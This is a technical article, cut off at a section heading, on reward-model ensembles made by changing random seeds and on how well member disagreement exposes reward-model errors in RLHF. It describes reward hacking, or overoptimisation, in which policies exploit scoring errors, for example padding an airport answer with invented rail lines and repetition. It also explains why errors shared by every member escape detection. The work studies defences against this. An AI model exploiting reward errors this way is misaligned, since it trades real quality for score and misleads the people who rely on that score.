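# Reward-model ensembles made by changing random seeds: how much their members disagree, and whether it is enough

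## How the ensembles are built and used

A reward model is a language model that takes a prompt and an answer and outputs a numerical score instead of text. The score is meant to predict how well people would like the answer. Developers use these scores to train other language models on tasks where no program can check whether an answer is good and where asking people to judge millions of answers would cost too much. This procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

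A reward-model ensemble is a group of reward models that score the same answers. The easiest way to make one is to run the same training several times and change only the random seed, the number that fixes a computer's "random" choices. The resulting models differ a little. When their scores for an answer differ widely, they cannot all be right, and researchers hope these differences identify the answers on which a single reward model would mislead training. They disagree about whether changing the seed makes the scores differ enough for this.

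### Training on preference pairs

The training data are usually comparisons, because people struggle to grade on a consistent scale. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) showed people short clips of simulated robots and Atari games, and found it much easier to get consistent comparisons than consistent scores. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) asked labellers to read a Reddit post and pick the better of two summaries, and published more than 64,000 of these judgements.

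Each comparison gives a prompt $x$, a preferred answer $y^+$ and a rejected answer $y^-$. The Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952, turns the two rewards into a probability:

$$P(y^+ \text{ beats } y^- \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y^+) - r(x,y^-)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Equal rewards give a probability of 50%, a gap of one point gives 73% and a gap of two gives 88%. Christiano and colleagues liken this to Elo ratings in chess, where the difference between two players' points estimates the chance that one beats the other. Training adjusts the reward model's weights to minimise the average of

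$$-\log \sigma\big(r(x,y^+) - r(x,y^-)\big)$$

over all pairs. A pair with a two-point gap in the right direction costs 0.13; the same gap in the wrong direction costs 2.13. The loss therefore pushes hardest on the pairs that the model gets badly wrong.

No reward model fits human judgement exactly, in part because human judgement is noisy. Stiennon and colleagues found that labellers agreed with the researchers on 77% of a set of comparisons, and that the researchers agreed with one another on 73%. In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (Coste, Anwar and colleagues, 2023), the small reward models matched the label on 60 to 75% of validation pairs.

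### Using the score to steer a policy

The language model that the reward model steers is the policy. The simplest way to steer it involves no further training. In best-of-n, the policy draws $n$ answers to a prompt, the reward model scores them, and the user receives the one with the highest score. A larger $n$ means harder selection. The usual measure of how far this moves the output away from the original policy is the KL divergence, which for best-of-n has a simple formula:

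$$\mathrm{KL} = \log n - \frac{n-1}{n}$$

Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) treat this expression as an upper bound in *Helping or Herding?*, while others use it as the value itself. Sixteen answers give about 1.8 nats (the unit of KL when the logarithm is natural), and 12,500 give about 8.4. Each further nat requires nearly three times as many answers, so strong optimisation this way takes a lot of compute. Coste and colleagues used roughly 700 GPU-hours to draw and score 12,500 answers to each of 1,000 prompts.

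Reinforcement learning changes the policy itself. The policy writes an answer, the reward model scores it, and an algorithm, commonly proximal policy optimisation (PPO), adjusts the policy's weights to make high-scoring answers more likely. Left unchecked, this can end badly. Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, printed samples from a policy trained on the bare score, and Gleave and Irving (2022), in *Uncertainty Estimation for Language Reward Models*, describe such outputs as gibberish with a high reward. The standard remedy is to subtract a penalty for moving away from the starting policy:

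$$R(x,y) = r(x,y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{init}}(y \mid x)}$$

Here $\pi$ is the current policy, $\pi_{\text{init}}$ the policy before training, and $\beta$ the strength of the penalty. The average of the logarithm over the policy's own answers is the KL divergence. According to Stiennon and colleagues, the term keeps the policy from collapsing onto a single way of answering and keeps its answers close to those the reward model was trained on.

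### Overoptimisation

Even with a penalty, optimising against a reward model can lead to overoptimisation, where the model's score keeps rising while true quality falls. Stiennon and colleagues trained policies against one reward model with weaker and weaker KL penalties and asked labellers to compare the resulting summaries with human-written ones. Light optimisation improved the summaries, but further optimisation made them worse, until the reward model's predictions were the opposite of what people preferred.

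Coste and colleagues give an example from a policy they trained by PPO against a single reward model. Asked for the airport closest to Seattle, the policy correctly names Seattle-Tacoma. It then adds commuter rail lines that do not exist and repeats at length that the airport is "a popular destination for travelers from around the world". Coste and colleagues suspect that the reward model had come to give long answers high scores whatever their content, and that the policy learned to exploit this error.

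Because human judgements are costly, most measurements of the effect use a simulation in which a larger reward model, the gold reward model, plays the part of the human judge. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, used this set-up to fit the gold score as a function of $d = \sqrt{\mathrm{KL}}$:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d)$$

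The coefficients $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are fitted separately for each method (this $\beta$ is unrelated to the penalty strength above). For best-of-n, the gold score peaks at $d = \alpha/2\beta$, and past $d = \alpha/\beta$ the policy is worse than before any selection. Larger reward models and more training data delay the decline. *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) reports the same pattern with newer models, where performance can level off or degrade beyond a certain KL budget. Its gold reward model has 70 billion parameters and its proxies have 0.6 to 4 billion.

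Random noise in the scores would not by itself produce the decline. Suppose the score is true quality plus independent noise, both normally distributed. Choosing high scores then partly means choosing lucky noise, and Gao and colleagues show that each extra point of score brings on average only

$$\frac{\mathrm{Var}(\text{quality})}{\mathrm{Var}(\text{quality}) + \mathrm{Var}(\text{noise})}$$

of a point of quality. That fraction is smaller than one but never negative, so noise of this kind slows improvement without reversing it. The reversal needs some other sort of error, such as a score that climbs with length regardless of content.

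The KL penalty does little about such errors. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, it acted much like stopping training early. The gold score depended on how far the policy had moved, regardless of the penalty, though they warn that this result may be sensitive to training settings. Eisenstein and colleagues add that developers often want the policy to move a long way, provided the improvement is real. The KL penalty penalizes all movement alike, whereas an ensemble could in principle penalize only movement toward answers whose scores are doubtful.

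### The seed recipe

To build a fine-tuning-seed ensemble, a developer starts from one pretrained language model, the base model, and proceeds as follows.

1. Copy the base model's weights. Coste and colleagues first fine-tuned the base on 10,000 demonstrations so that it would follow instructions.
2. Remove the last layer, which turns the model's internal features into predictions of the next token.
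3. Attach an output head in its place. This is a linear layer with random starting weights that turns the features into one number.
4. Shuffle the preference pairs.
5. Fine-tune all the weights, those of the copied network as well as those of the head, on the loss above.
6. Return to the untouched base model, take a new seed, and repeat until there are enough members. Five is the usual number.

Coste and colleagues train the ensemble members "using identical data and hyperparameters but with different random seeds". The seed changes the reward head's initial weights and the order of the data. They built the reward models from language models with 14 million, 70 million and 1.4 billion parameters. Removing the token-predicting layer reduced these to 7 million, 44 million and 1.3 billion.

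Two members of such an ensemble differ in the head's starting weights, which pairs share a batch, and the order of the batches. If the training uses dropout, which switches off random parts of the network at each step, they also differ in which parts are switched off. This last difference is often small or absent. Eisenstein and colleagues used a dropout rate of 5% for their preference-trained reward models, and Ziegler and colleagues turned dropout off.

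Apart from the random seed, every member has the same base model, training pairs, labels (including any mistakes), learning rate and number of passes through the data. When Coste and colleagues flipped 25% of the labels to imitate human disagreement, every member trained on the same flipped labels.

The seed sets only a tiny fraction of a new member's starting weights. Ziegler and colleagues put their head on a version of GPT-2 with 774 million parameters and 1,280 final features, so the seed set about one starting weight in 600,000. Training can still spread this randomness to the rest of the network. The score is $r = w \cdot h$, where $h$ is the vector of final features and $w$ is the head. For one pair of answers, a step of gradient descent moves the head along $h^+ - h^-$, the preferred answer's features minus the rejected answer's. All members compute the same features at the start,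 so the same pair moves all their heads in the same direction. The step also moves the preferred answer's features along $w$ and the rejected answer's features against it. Because $w$ is different in every member, the layers below the head also change differently in each one. Gleave and Irving expect the members to end up with different weights at every layer. Different weights do not necessarily produce different scores, however.

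### Combining the scores

An aggregation rule turns the members' scores $r_1, \dots, r_k$ for an answer into the single reward that best-of-n or PPO uses. Write $\mu$ for their mean and $s^2$ for their variance:

$$\mu = \frac{1}{k}\sum_i r_i, \qquad s^2 = \frac{1}{k}\sum_i (r_i - \mu)^2$$

Suppose five members score three answers to one prompt, and answer A is actually the best. The members give A the scores 1.0, 1.1, 0.9, 1.0 and 1.0. Answer B exploits an error in one member and receives 3.0, 0.6, 0.8, 0.7 and 0.9. Answer C exploits an error that all five members share and receives 2.0, 2.1, 1.9, 2.0 and 2.0.

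| Rule | Formula | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | $\mu$ | 1.00 | 1.20 | 2.00 |
| Median | middle value of the $r_i$ | 1.00 | 0.80 | 2.00 |
| Minimum | $\min_i r_i$ | 0.90 | 0.60 | 1.90 |
| Mean minus standard deviation | $\mu - s$ | 0.94 | 0.29 | 1.94 |
| Mean minus variance penalty ($\lambda = 0.5$) | $\mu - \lambda s^2$ | 1.00 | 0.79 | 2.00 |

The mean ranks B above A because one inflated score is enough to raise an average, which is why Coste and colleagues do not count it as a conservative rule. The other four rules rank A above B. The minimum has the clearest guarantee, since it cannot overestimate an answer as long as one member does not, but it can also hold the policy back because it always uses the lowest score. All five rules rank C first. The members agree on C, so there is no spread to penalise, and no formula based only on their scores can distinguish such a shared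 error from a good answer.

Coste and colleagues tested the mean, the minimum (which they call worst-case optimisation) and the variance penalty (uncertainty-weighted optimisation). Eisenstein and colleagues used the mean, the median, the minimum and the mean minus the standard deviation. The variance and standard deviation penalties respond differently to the scale of the rewards. If every score doubles, the mean and standard deviation also double, but the variance quadruples. A value of $\lambda$ that suits one set of reward models may therefore be too strong or too weak for another, although Coste and colleagues found that most reasonable values worked in their experiments.

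### The free constant

The rules in the table assume that a score of 1.0 means the same thing in every member. Bradley-Terry training does not ensure this. Take a trained reward model and add to its scores an amount $C(x)$ that depends on the prompt but not on the answer:

$$r'(x,y) = r(x,y) + C(x)$$

The added $C(x)$ cancels in the difference $r'(x,y^+) - r'(x,y^-)$, so every predicted probability and the loss stay the same. Training therefore does not favor one $C(x)$ over another.

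With a single reward model, adding a constant to the scores of every answer to a prompt is harmless. Best-of-n only compares answers to the same prompt, and in reinforcement learning a bonus that every answer to a prompt receives does not favour any of them. Taking the mean of an ensemble is also safe, because the members' constants average out to one constant per prompt. Taking the minimum is not. Suppose two of three members score answer P one point above answer Q, while the third scores Q one point above P and happens to score this prompt's answers five points lower than the others do. The minimum is then the third member's score for both answers, so Q wins and the other two members have no effect. The median fails in a similar way when the constants are far apart, because the member with the middle constant always decides.

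Penalties on spread suffer too. If member $i$ carries the constant $C_i$, the variance of the shifted scores is

$$\mathrm{Var}(r_i + C_i) = \mathrm{Var}(r_i) + \mathrm{Var}(C_i) + 2\,\mathrm{Cov}(r_i, C_i)$$

The middle term is the same for all answers to a prompt, so it is harmless. The covariance differs between answers, and it raises the penalty on those that score well with members whose constants happen to be high, regardless of the answers' quality.

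Eisenstein and colleagues point out this problem and fix it with a small extra term that pulls the sum of the two rewards in each pair toward zero. As a loss to minimise, their objective is

$$-\log \sigma(r^+ - r^-) + \eta\,(r^+ + r^-)^2$$

with $\eta = 0.01$ in their preference experiments. (Their printed equation adds the term to a log-likelihood that training maximises, which would reward large sums; as a penalty it belongs with the loss.) Adding $C$ to both rewards changes their sum by $2C$, so the constant now has a cost, and the cheapest choice puts the midpoint of the pair at zero. The gap between the two rewards does not appear in the extra term, which leaves the preference itself alone, at least when each prompt has one pair. With more answers per prompt the term can pull against the data. If people prefer a to b and b to c, then sums of zero in both pairs would force a and c to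 the same score. That is one reason to keep $\eta$ small.

Other work standardises scores more coarsely. Gao and colleagues shift each reward model so that the starting policy's average reward is zero, and Stiennon and colleagues shift theirs so that human-written summaries average zero. Because each model gets a single shift, constants that differ from prompt to prompt remain. Reward models trained on labels for single answers, such as whether a summary is consistent with its source, do not have this problem, because each label constrains the score itself.

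### Cost and origins

The main appeal of varying only the fine-tuning seed is that training the ensemble takes relatively little compute. Larger reward models also resist overoptimisation better, but each needs a larger pretrained language model to start from, and pretraining takes most of the compute. Coste and colleagues argue that fine-tuning several copies of an existing model takes little compute by comparison, and that the benefit adds to that of using a larger model. The ensemble does take more compute to run, since every member must score every answer. A pretraining-seed ensemble, whose members each start from a separately pretrained base model, loses most of the saving in training compute. To build theirs, Eisenstein and colleagues had to pretrain five language models from scratch at each of three sizes, up to 3 billion parameters.

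Starting from a pretrained model also saves human labour. Gleave and Irving estimate that 100,000 comparisons, at five minutes each, would take more than four years of full-time work, and a model that had to learn language from the comparisons alone would need far more of them.

Varying only the seed is an older idea than language reward models. In *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles*, Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell (2016) trained several neural networks on the same data, each with its own random starting weights and data order, and used their combined predictions to estimate uncertainty. They found that these two sources of randomness were enough. Giving each network its own random resample of the data made the results worse, since a resample contains only about 63% of the distinct examples. They recommended five networks as a default. Coste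 and colleagues cite the paper for their choice to train every reward model on the full dataset. In these deep ensembles, though, the seed determined every starting weight, and the members did not share a pretrained model.

Christiano and colleagues brought ensembles to reward learning. They usually trained three reward predictors, each on its own resample of the comparisons, then normalised and averaged their outputs. They used the spread between predictors to choose which clips to show people next. They called this method crude, and it made performance worse on some tasks. The predictors were small, and the ones for robotics had two layers of 64 units. These predictors, too, did not start from a language model.

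In 2019, Ziegler and colleagues added a random linear head to a pretrained language model, but they trained only one reward model at a time. Gleave and Irving extended this approach to an ensemble. They copied one language model several times, gave each copy a new random final layer and fine-tuned the whole network on its own random half of the comparisons. The disagreement between members was only weakly related to their errors, and Gleave and Irving suspected that the members stayed too similar because they all started from the same pretrained model. Coste and colleagues later used an ensemble to reduce overoptimisation, without giving each member a random subset of the data, and had encouraging results in simulation. Eisenstein and colleagues then reported that ensembles gave weaker protection against overoptimisation.

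## Theory: what disagreement between members can reveal

Disagreement between ensemble members can reveal only errors that the members do not all make. Its usefulness therefore depends on how much of their error the members share, and we can express this dependence exactly with a little algebra.

### Shared and individual error

Write $q$ for the true quality of an answer and $e_i = r_i - q$ for member $i$'s error on it. Each member of a fine-tuning-seed ensemble is one draw of the seed. Let $\bar r$ be the answer's average score over all the seeds that could have come up. Each error then splits in two:

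$$e_i = c + u_i, \qquad c = \bar r - q, \qquad u_i = r_i - \bar r$$

The shared error $c$ is the error that would remain after averaging over infinitely many seeds. The individual error $u_i$ comes from the randomness of one training run. It averages to zero over seeds and is independent across members because the seeds are independent. Mistaken labels, gaps in the data and concepts that the base model lacks contribute to $c$ to the extent that they affect every run in the same way.

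Subtracting the ensemble's mean $\mu$ from one member's score gives

$$r_i - \mu = u_i - \frac{1}{k}\sum_j u_j$$

Both $q$ and $c$ have cancelled, so any measure of spread depends on the individual errors alone.

To compare the sizes of the two parts, take all the answers that a policy might give to one prompt. Let $v$ be the variance of a member's error over these answers and $\rho$ the correlation between two members' errors, and suppose both are the same throughout the ensemble. (The letters $s^2$ and $r$ already stand for the variance of the scores and for the reward.) The shared part then has variance $\rho v$ and the individual part $(1-\rho)v$. The error of the mean combines $k$ variances and $k(k-1)$ covariances:

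$$\mathrm{Var}(\text{error of the mean}) = \frac{kv + k(k-1)\rho v}{k^2} = \frac{v\,(1+(k-1)\rho)}{k} = \rho v + \frac{(1-\rho)v}{k}$$

The members' scores differ only through $k$ independent draws with variance $(1-\rho)v$. Their sample variance, which divides by $k-1$, therefore has the expected value

$$E[\text{disagreement}] = v\,(1-\rho)$$

The $s^2$ in the aggregation rules divides by $k$ instead and comes out smaller by a factor of $(k-1)/k$.

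Suppose five members each have error variance $v = 1$, and their errors have an illustrative correlation of 0.8. The mean's error variance is then $(1 + 4 \times 0.8)/5 = 0.84$, only 16% lower than a single member's. The variance among the members' scores is 0.2. Someone who assumed the errors were independent would divide this by five and estimate the mean's error variance as 0.04, when it is actually 21 times larger. Ten members would lower the mean's error variance to 0.82, and no number of members would lower it below 0.8. Averaging five such members therefore reduces error variance about as much as averaging 1.2 independent ones, and averaging infinitely many is equivalent to averaging 1.25.

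The same visible disagreement is compatible with very different amounts of error:

| Error variance of one member | Correlation | Expected disagreement | Error variance of the mean of five |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0 | 0.2 | 0.04 |
| 1 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.84 |
| 10 | 0.98 | 0.2 | 9.84 |

A related identity holds for every single answer, without any assumption about correlations. Krogh and Vedelsby proved it in 1994, and Wood, Mu and colleagues (2023), in *A Unified Theory of Diversity in Ensemble Learning*, extend it from squared error to other losses, including cross-entropy:

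$$(\mu - q)^2 = \frac{1}{k}\sum_i (r_i - q)^2 - s^2$$

The squared error of the mean equals the average squared error of the members minus their disagreement. In the example, averaged over answers, this is $0.84 = 1 - 0.16$. Disagreement thus measures how much averaging improves on a typical member, not how much error remains. Increasing disagreement does not necessarily reduce the remaining error. Adding random noise to each member's scores, for example, would increase disagreement but would raise the members' own errors by at least as much on average. Wood and colleagues therefore argue against maximising diversity and treat it as one side of a trade-off.

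### Three answers scored by five members

In a harder version of the earlier example of aggregation rules, the mean no longer separates a good answer from one that a single member overrates. Suppose A's true quality is 1.0, B's is 0.25 and C's is 0.

| Answer | Scores | Mean | Minimum | Variance $s^2$ | Mean $-\ 0.5\,s^2$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.0, 1.2, 0.9, 1.1, 0.8 | 1.00 | 0.8 | 0.02 | 0.99 |
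| B | 4.0, 0.2, 0.1, 0.3, 0.4 | 1.00 | 0.1 | 2.26 | −0.13 |
| C | 2.0, 2.1, 1.9, 2.0, 2.0 | 2.00 | 1.9 | 0.004 | 2.00 |

A and B have the same mean score because the first member overrates B by 3.75 points, and averaging leaves a fifth of that error, 0.75. B loses under both the minimum and the variance penalty. For B, the identity above gives $0.56 = 2.82 - 2.26$, so most of the members' squared error was individual and showed up as disagreement.

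For C, the equation is $4.000 = 4.004 - 0.004$. Almost all of the error is shared, and every rule again picks C. When all members overrate a response by the same amount, the mean, median and minimum rise by that amount and the variance does not change.

Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, prove the earlier claim that the scores alone cannot reveal such an error. They add an arbitrary function $h$ of the answer to the true quality and subtract it from every member's error, which leaves every score unchanged. If C were an excellent answer with a quality of 2.0, the members would have produced the same five scores. Telling the two cases apart requires outside evidence, such as a human judgement or a checkable answer, or an assumption about how the errors arise.

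For conservative rules to help, the spread must also vary from answer to answer. If every answer had normally distributed individual errors with a variance of 0.2, the minimum of five scores would fall on average 0.52 below $\bar r$ for every answer, which would not systematically favour any of them. Conservative rules could help if answers with a large shared error also had an unusually large spread, perhaps because both grow as answers become less like the training data. The spread would then be a useful warning of shared errors, even though the ensemble cannot measure them. The algebra does not guarantee this pattern or rule it out.

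### How selection magnifies the remaining error

Variance describes the error on a typical answer, but best-of-n picks an untypical one. Afrin and Shihab bound what happens when best-of-n selects by the ensemble mean. Let $v_m$ be the variance of the mean's error, 0.84 in the example. After removing any constant common to all answers to the prompt, the expected amount by which the ensemble overrates the chosen answer is at most

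$$\sqrt{2\,v_m \log n}$$

and the chosen answer falls short of the best available one by at most twice that in expectation. With normal errors and 16 answers, the first bound is 2.35 points for a single member, 2.16 for five members with a correlation of 0.8, and 1.05 for five independent members. Drawing 12,500 answers, as Coste and colleagues did, raises the middle figure to 3.98.

These results assume that the members' scores are on a common scale and that their errors average zero over the answers the policy draws. The errors must also be sub-Gaussian, meaning that large errors are no more frequent than under a normal distribution of a given width. That width replaces $v_m$ when the errors are not normal. A search may adapt to earlier scores only if the errors still meet these conditions given everything observed so far. Reinforcement learning can violate these conditions by moving the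 policy toward answers that the reward models overrate. The bounds are also loose. In Afrin and Shihab's simulations with normal errors, the shortfall in quality never exceeded 12% of its bound.

The variance of the error also doesn't describe its shape, which matters more for overoptimisation. Normally distributed errors unrelated to quality satisfy all the assumptions but do not cause overoptimisation by themselves, whereas errors that favour longer responses can. Two ensembles with the same $v_m$ could therefore give very different results under heavy optimisation.

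Afrin and Shihab also tested real reward models, though none that differed only in seed. They used five public models, three based on DeBERTa, one on Gemma and one on Mistral, to choose among 32 answers to each of 120 school mathematics problems. Choosing by the mean of all five gave a correct answer 10% of the time, about 3 percentage points more than single models averaged. Using the minimum or a penalty for spread gave 10.8%, too close to the mean's result to count as a difference. The test was narrow, because the small language model that wrote the answers got only 3% of them right. In a separate run, four of the models, from all three families, were equivalent to only about 1.5 independent ones, so even reward models with different base models can share much of their error, at least when another reward model serves as the measure of quality.

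That last condition matters because an imperfect measure of quality distorts the split. If the measure has independent noise with variance $\tau^2$, every member's apparent error contains the same noise, with its sign reversed. This noise cannot be distinguished from shared error, and it leaves disagreement unchanged. In a simulation where the true error variance of the mean was 0.625, noise with a variance of 1 raised the estimate to 1.626. Using two measures with independent noise, and taking the covariance of the two sets of apparent errors, reduced the estimate to 0.623. Two language models from related families would hardly qualify as independent measures. Afrin and Shihab used correct mathematics answers as one of their two measures, but their method still gave no useful guarantee from 80 pairs of answers. They estimate that it would need about 100,000.

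### What a very large ensemble converges to

Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues (2026), in *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment*, follow the error through to the trained policy. They study the exact optimum of the KL-penalised objective. For a reward $R$ and a penalty of strength $\beta$, that optimum is

$$\pi_R(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{init}}(y \mid x)\, e^{R(x,y)/\beta}$$

An error of size $N$ in the reward multiplies an answer's weight by $e^{N/\beta}$, so shared errors have a much larger effect when the penalty $\beta$ is small. The shared error of 2.0 on answer C would multiply C's weight by about 7 at $\beta = 1$, 55 at $\beta = 0.5$ and 22,000 at $\beta = 0.2$, before rescaling the probabilities to sum to one.

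Their theorem on ensembles concerns the mean of $k$ reward models drawn independently from one distribution, for which they give different training runs as an example. All rewards must be bounded. Write $R_k$ for the mean of the $k$ members. As $k$ grows,

$$E_{\pi_{R_k}}[q] \;\to\; E_{\pi_{\bar r}}[q]$$

and the expected gap shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{k}$. The policy trained on the ensemble comes to perform like one trained on the average of all possible members. It reaches the true optimum if that average equals true quality, in other words if the members are unbiased.

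The proof has two steps. First, Monteiro Paes and colleagues show that two similar rewards lead to policies of similar quality:

$$\big|E_{\pi_R}[q] - E_{\pi_S}[q]\big| \le C_\beta \cdot \mathrm{sd}(q)\cdot \|R - S\|$$

Here $\mathrm{sd}(q)$ is the standard deviation of quality over the starting policy's answers, and $\|R-S\|$ is the root mean square difference between the rewards $R$ and $S$ on those answers. Second, the products of different members' individual errors average to zero, so the mean of $k$ independent members lies within about $\sigma_u/\sqrt{k}$ of $\bar r$, where $\sigma_u$ is the typical size of an individual error. The paper writes out this second step only for unbiased members, but the same argument covers biased members if their mean is compared with $\bar r$ instead of $q$.

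The guarantee is weak for an ensemble of five because the constant $C_\beta$ can be as large as $e^{2B/\beta}/\beta$, where $B$ is the largest absolute reward. For rewards between −1 and 1, that is 7.4 at $\beta = 1$ and 4.9 billion at $\beta = 0.1$. These are worst cases, and the actual gap may be far smaller. The theorem also covers only the mean, not the minimum or penalties on spread. Monteiro Paes and colleagues ran no experiments with ensembles, but they found that best-of-n came close to the theoretical optimum on two tasks while PPO fell well short, so the theorem probably describes best-of-n better than PPO.

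For a fine-tuning-seed ensemble, the distribution in the theorem is the distribution over seeds, with one base model and one set of labels. Unbiasedness would require random heads and shuffled data to cancel every mistake in the labels and every flaw in the base model, and there is no reason to expect that. Monteiro Paes and colleagues expect members that share a base model to make correlated errors, and they offer the theorem's biased case as an explanation of Eisenstein and colleagues' results.

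The free constant for each prompt is harmless here too, so the requirement is slightly weaker than it looks. But Bradley-Terry training can leave more than one constant per prompt undetermined. Suppose labellers compare worked solutions only with other worked solutions, and bare answers only with other bare answers. Adding ten points to the reward of every worked solution then leaves the training loss unchanged, although it would push the policy strongly toward worked solutions. Something other than the preference data must determine the offset between the two groups, and the random seed may be one such factor.

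### What a random head leaves behind

The effect of the seed is easiest to follow when the base model stays frozen and only the output head learns. Each training pair then contributes one vector, the feature difference $d_j = h_j^+ - h_j^-$. The loss for a head $w$ is

$$L(w) = -\frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m} \log\sigma(w\cdot d_j), \qquad \nabla L(w) = -\frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m} \sigma(-w\cdot d_j)\,d_j$$

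This is logistic regression, so the loss is convex and has no separate valleys in which different starting points could get stuck. Every gradient is a weighted sum of the vectors $d_j$, so gradient descent can move the head only in directions within their span, the set of all their weighted sums. The part of the starting head perpendicular to the span does not change.

Take a new pair of answers with feature difference $d$, and split it into a part $d_\parallel$ inside the span and a part $d_\perp$ at right angles to it. If the labels conflict enough for the loss to have a minimum, fully trained members agree on the head inside the span. Call it $w^*$. For member $i$, which started from the head $w_{0,i}$, the gap between the two scores is

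$$w^*\cdot d_\parallel + w_{0,i}\cdot d_\perp$$

The first term, including any error in it, is the same in every member, so all the disagreement comes from the second. Suppose the answers in each training pair either both cite a source or both don't. Two heads that start with weights of 0.3 and −0.1 on that feature will keep those weights, and the two members will give opposite rankings to answers that differ only in whether they cite a source. But if the training pairs often differ in length and labellers tended to prefer the longer answer, every head ends up with the same positive weight on length. The excessive reward for length that Coste and colleagues suspected in their reward model would then be an error shared by all the members.

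Disagreement of this kind appears where it should, where the data provide no information, but its size is arbitrary. If the starting weights are independent with variance $\tau_0^2$, the second term has variance $\tau_0^2\,\|d_\perp\|^2$ across seeds. Doubling the scale of the starting weights quadruples this variance, and starting every head at zero removes it. The variance therefore depends on a setting the developer chose and need not match how wrong the members are likely to be. Weight decay, which shrinks all weights a little at each step, gradually erases the part of the starting weights that would otherwise survive training. Pulling each head toward its own starting values instead would preserve it.

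With a dataset as large as that of Stiennon and colleagues and a head as small as that of Ziegler and colleagues, there are about 50 comparisons for every feature, so the feature differences probably span the whole space. In that case $d_\perp$ is zero and fully trained heads coincide. But training usually stops earlier. Near the minimum, $T$ steps of gradient descent with learning rate $\eta$ multiply the remaining difference between two heads by about $e^{-\eta\kappa T}$, where $\kappa$ is the curvature of the loss in the direction concerned. The curvature is small in directions where few pairs differ, so the heads' initial differences shrink slowly there. This analysis is based on the algebra of plain gradient descent, not on experiments with reward models. Adam, an optimiser that rescales each weight's step separately, can move the head outside the span of the feature differences, so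 the result is only approximate for models trained with it.

### Training the whole network

In full fine-tuning, members with different heads also change the same features in different directions. *Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution* (Kumar, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2022) analyses this in a simplified model with two linear layers, where an input $x$ has features $Bx$ and prediction $w\cdot Bx$. The gradient with respect to $B$ is the head multiplied by a weighted sum of the training inputs. If an input $z$ is at right angles to all the training inputs, every member therefore keeps the pretrained features $B_0 z$, and the members' predictions for $z$ can differ only through their final heads.

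In this model, the final weights always depend partly on the starting head. The gradients of the two layers are linked in a way that keeps the matrix $ww^\top - BB^\top$ constant during training if the steps are very small. Two members whose starting heads differ by more than a sign must therefore end with different weights, even if they fit the training data equally well. Kumar and colleagues prove their results for squared error and infinitely small steps. The two properties used here also hold for the preference loss, with differences between inputs in place of the inputs, but not for Adam or for a network with nonlinear layers.

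The effect of the seed probably depends on the size of the head's initial weights. If they are very small, almost no gradient reaches the base model in the first steps. Meanwhile, the head moves along the average of the vectors $d_j$, which is the same for every member, and this shared component soon outweighs the random one. By the time the base model starts to change, the gradients push it in nearly the same direction in every member. With larger initial weights, these directions would differ more between members. This argument, too, has not been tested directly.

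Some developers train the head alone first and then the whole network. In image classification, Kumar and colleagues found that this made the features move 10 to 100 times less than ordinary fine-tuning did and gave better accuracy on unfamiliar data. *How to prepare your task head for finetuning* (2023) treats the length of the first stage as adjustable, since stopping it early lets the features adapt mildly. For an ensemble, the first stage would probably have a drawback, because it brings the heads close together before they can push the base models apart. The members may then be more alike, even if each one is better.

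### Batch order

The seed also shuffles the training pairs. With a frozen base model, the order of the batches changes the head's path but not the minimum it approaches. Stopping early or keeping the learning rate constant leaves some difference between members. With plain gradient descent, this difference lies within the span of the training data, so batch order alone cannot make members disagree about a feature that the data never test.

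When all the weights train, the order could matter more, because each step changes the features from which the next gradient is computed. For a single swap the effect is small. Let $g_a$ and $g_b$ be the gradients of two batches and $H_a$ and $H_b$ the matrices of second derivatives of their losses. Training on batch $a$ and then $b$, instead of $b$ and then $a$, changes the final weights by about

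$$\eta^2\,(H_b\, g_a - H_a\, g_b)$$

Each step moves the weights by an amount proportional to $\eta$, while the effect of a swap is proportional to $\eta^2$. Because fine-tuning uses small learning rates, the effect of one swap is small compared with that of a step. But thousands of swaps can add up, and a nonlinear network may amplify them, so this formula does not determine how far apart two complete runs end.

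An experiment outside reward modelling separates the two sources of randomness. *Predicting the Performance of Foundation Models via Agreement-on-the-Line* (2024) starts from a single base model and varies the random head, the order of the data and the choice of data one at a time. Models with different random heads agreed less on unfamiliar data to the extent that their accuracy fell there. Models that differed only in data order, or that trained on different random tenths of the data, agreed almost as much on unfamiliar data as on familiar data, even where they had become less accurate.

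The contrast was sharpest when only the head was trained. The test used agreement between models to predict their accuracy on corrupted images, and the average error was 15% with random heads, 37% with different data orders and 36% with different subsets. For fully trained language models tested on an unfamiliar set of sentence pairs, the errors were 11.7%, 15.4% and 15.5%, respectively. The paper doesn't explain the pattern, but a possible explanation follows from the frozen-feature algebra. Models that start from the same head keep the same weights in directions the data do not constrain, whatever the data order. Full training also moves the base models apart, so the source of randomness should matter less, which is consistent with the smaller gaps between those errors. These models classified images and text or answered questions by marking a passage, and none of them scored answers for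 a policy to exploit.

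## Experiments with simulated human labels

Theory does not settle how much of a reward model's error changes with the seed, so whether an ensemble helps has to be tested by experiment. Coste and colleagues rebuilt Gao and colleagues' gold-reward-model design with open models and data, and ran what they describe as the first study of ensembles as a defence against overoptimisation in language models. Their results remain the main evidence in favour of ensembles made by changing the seed.

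### The simulated judge

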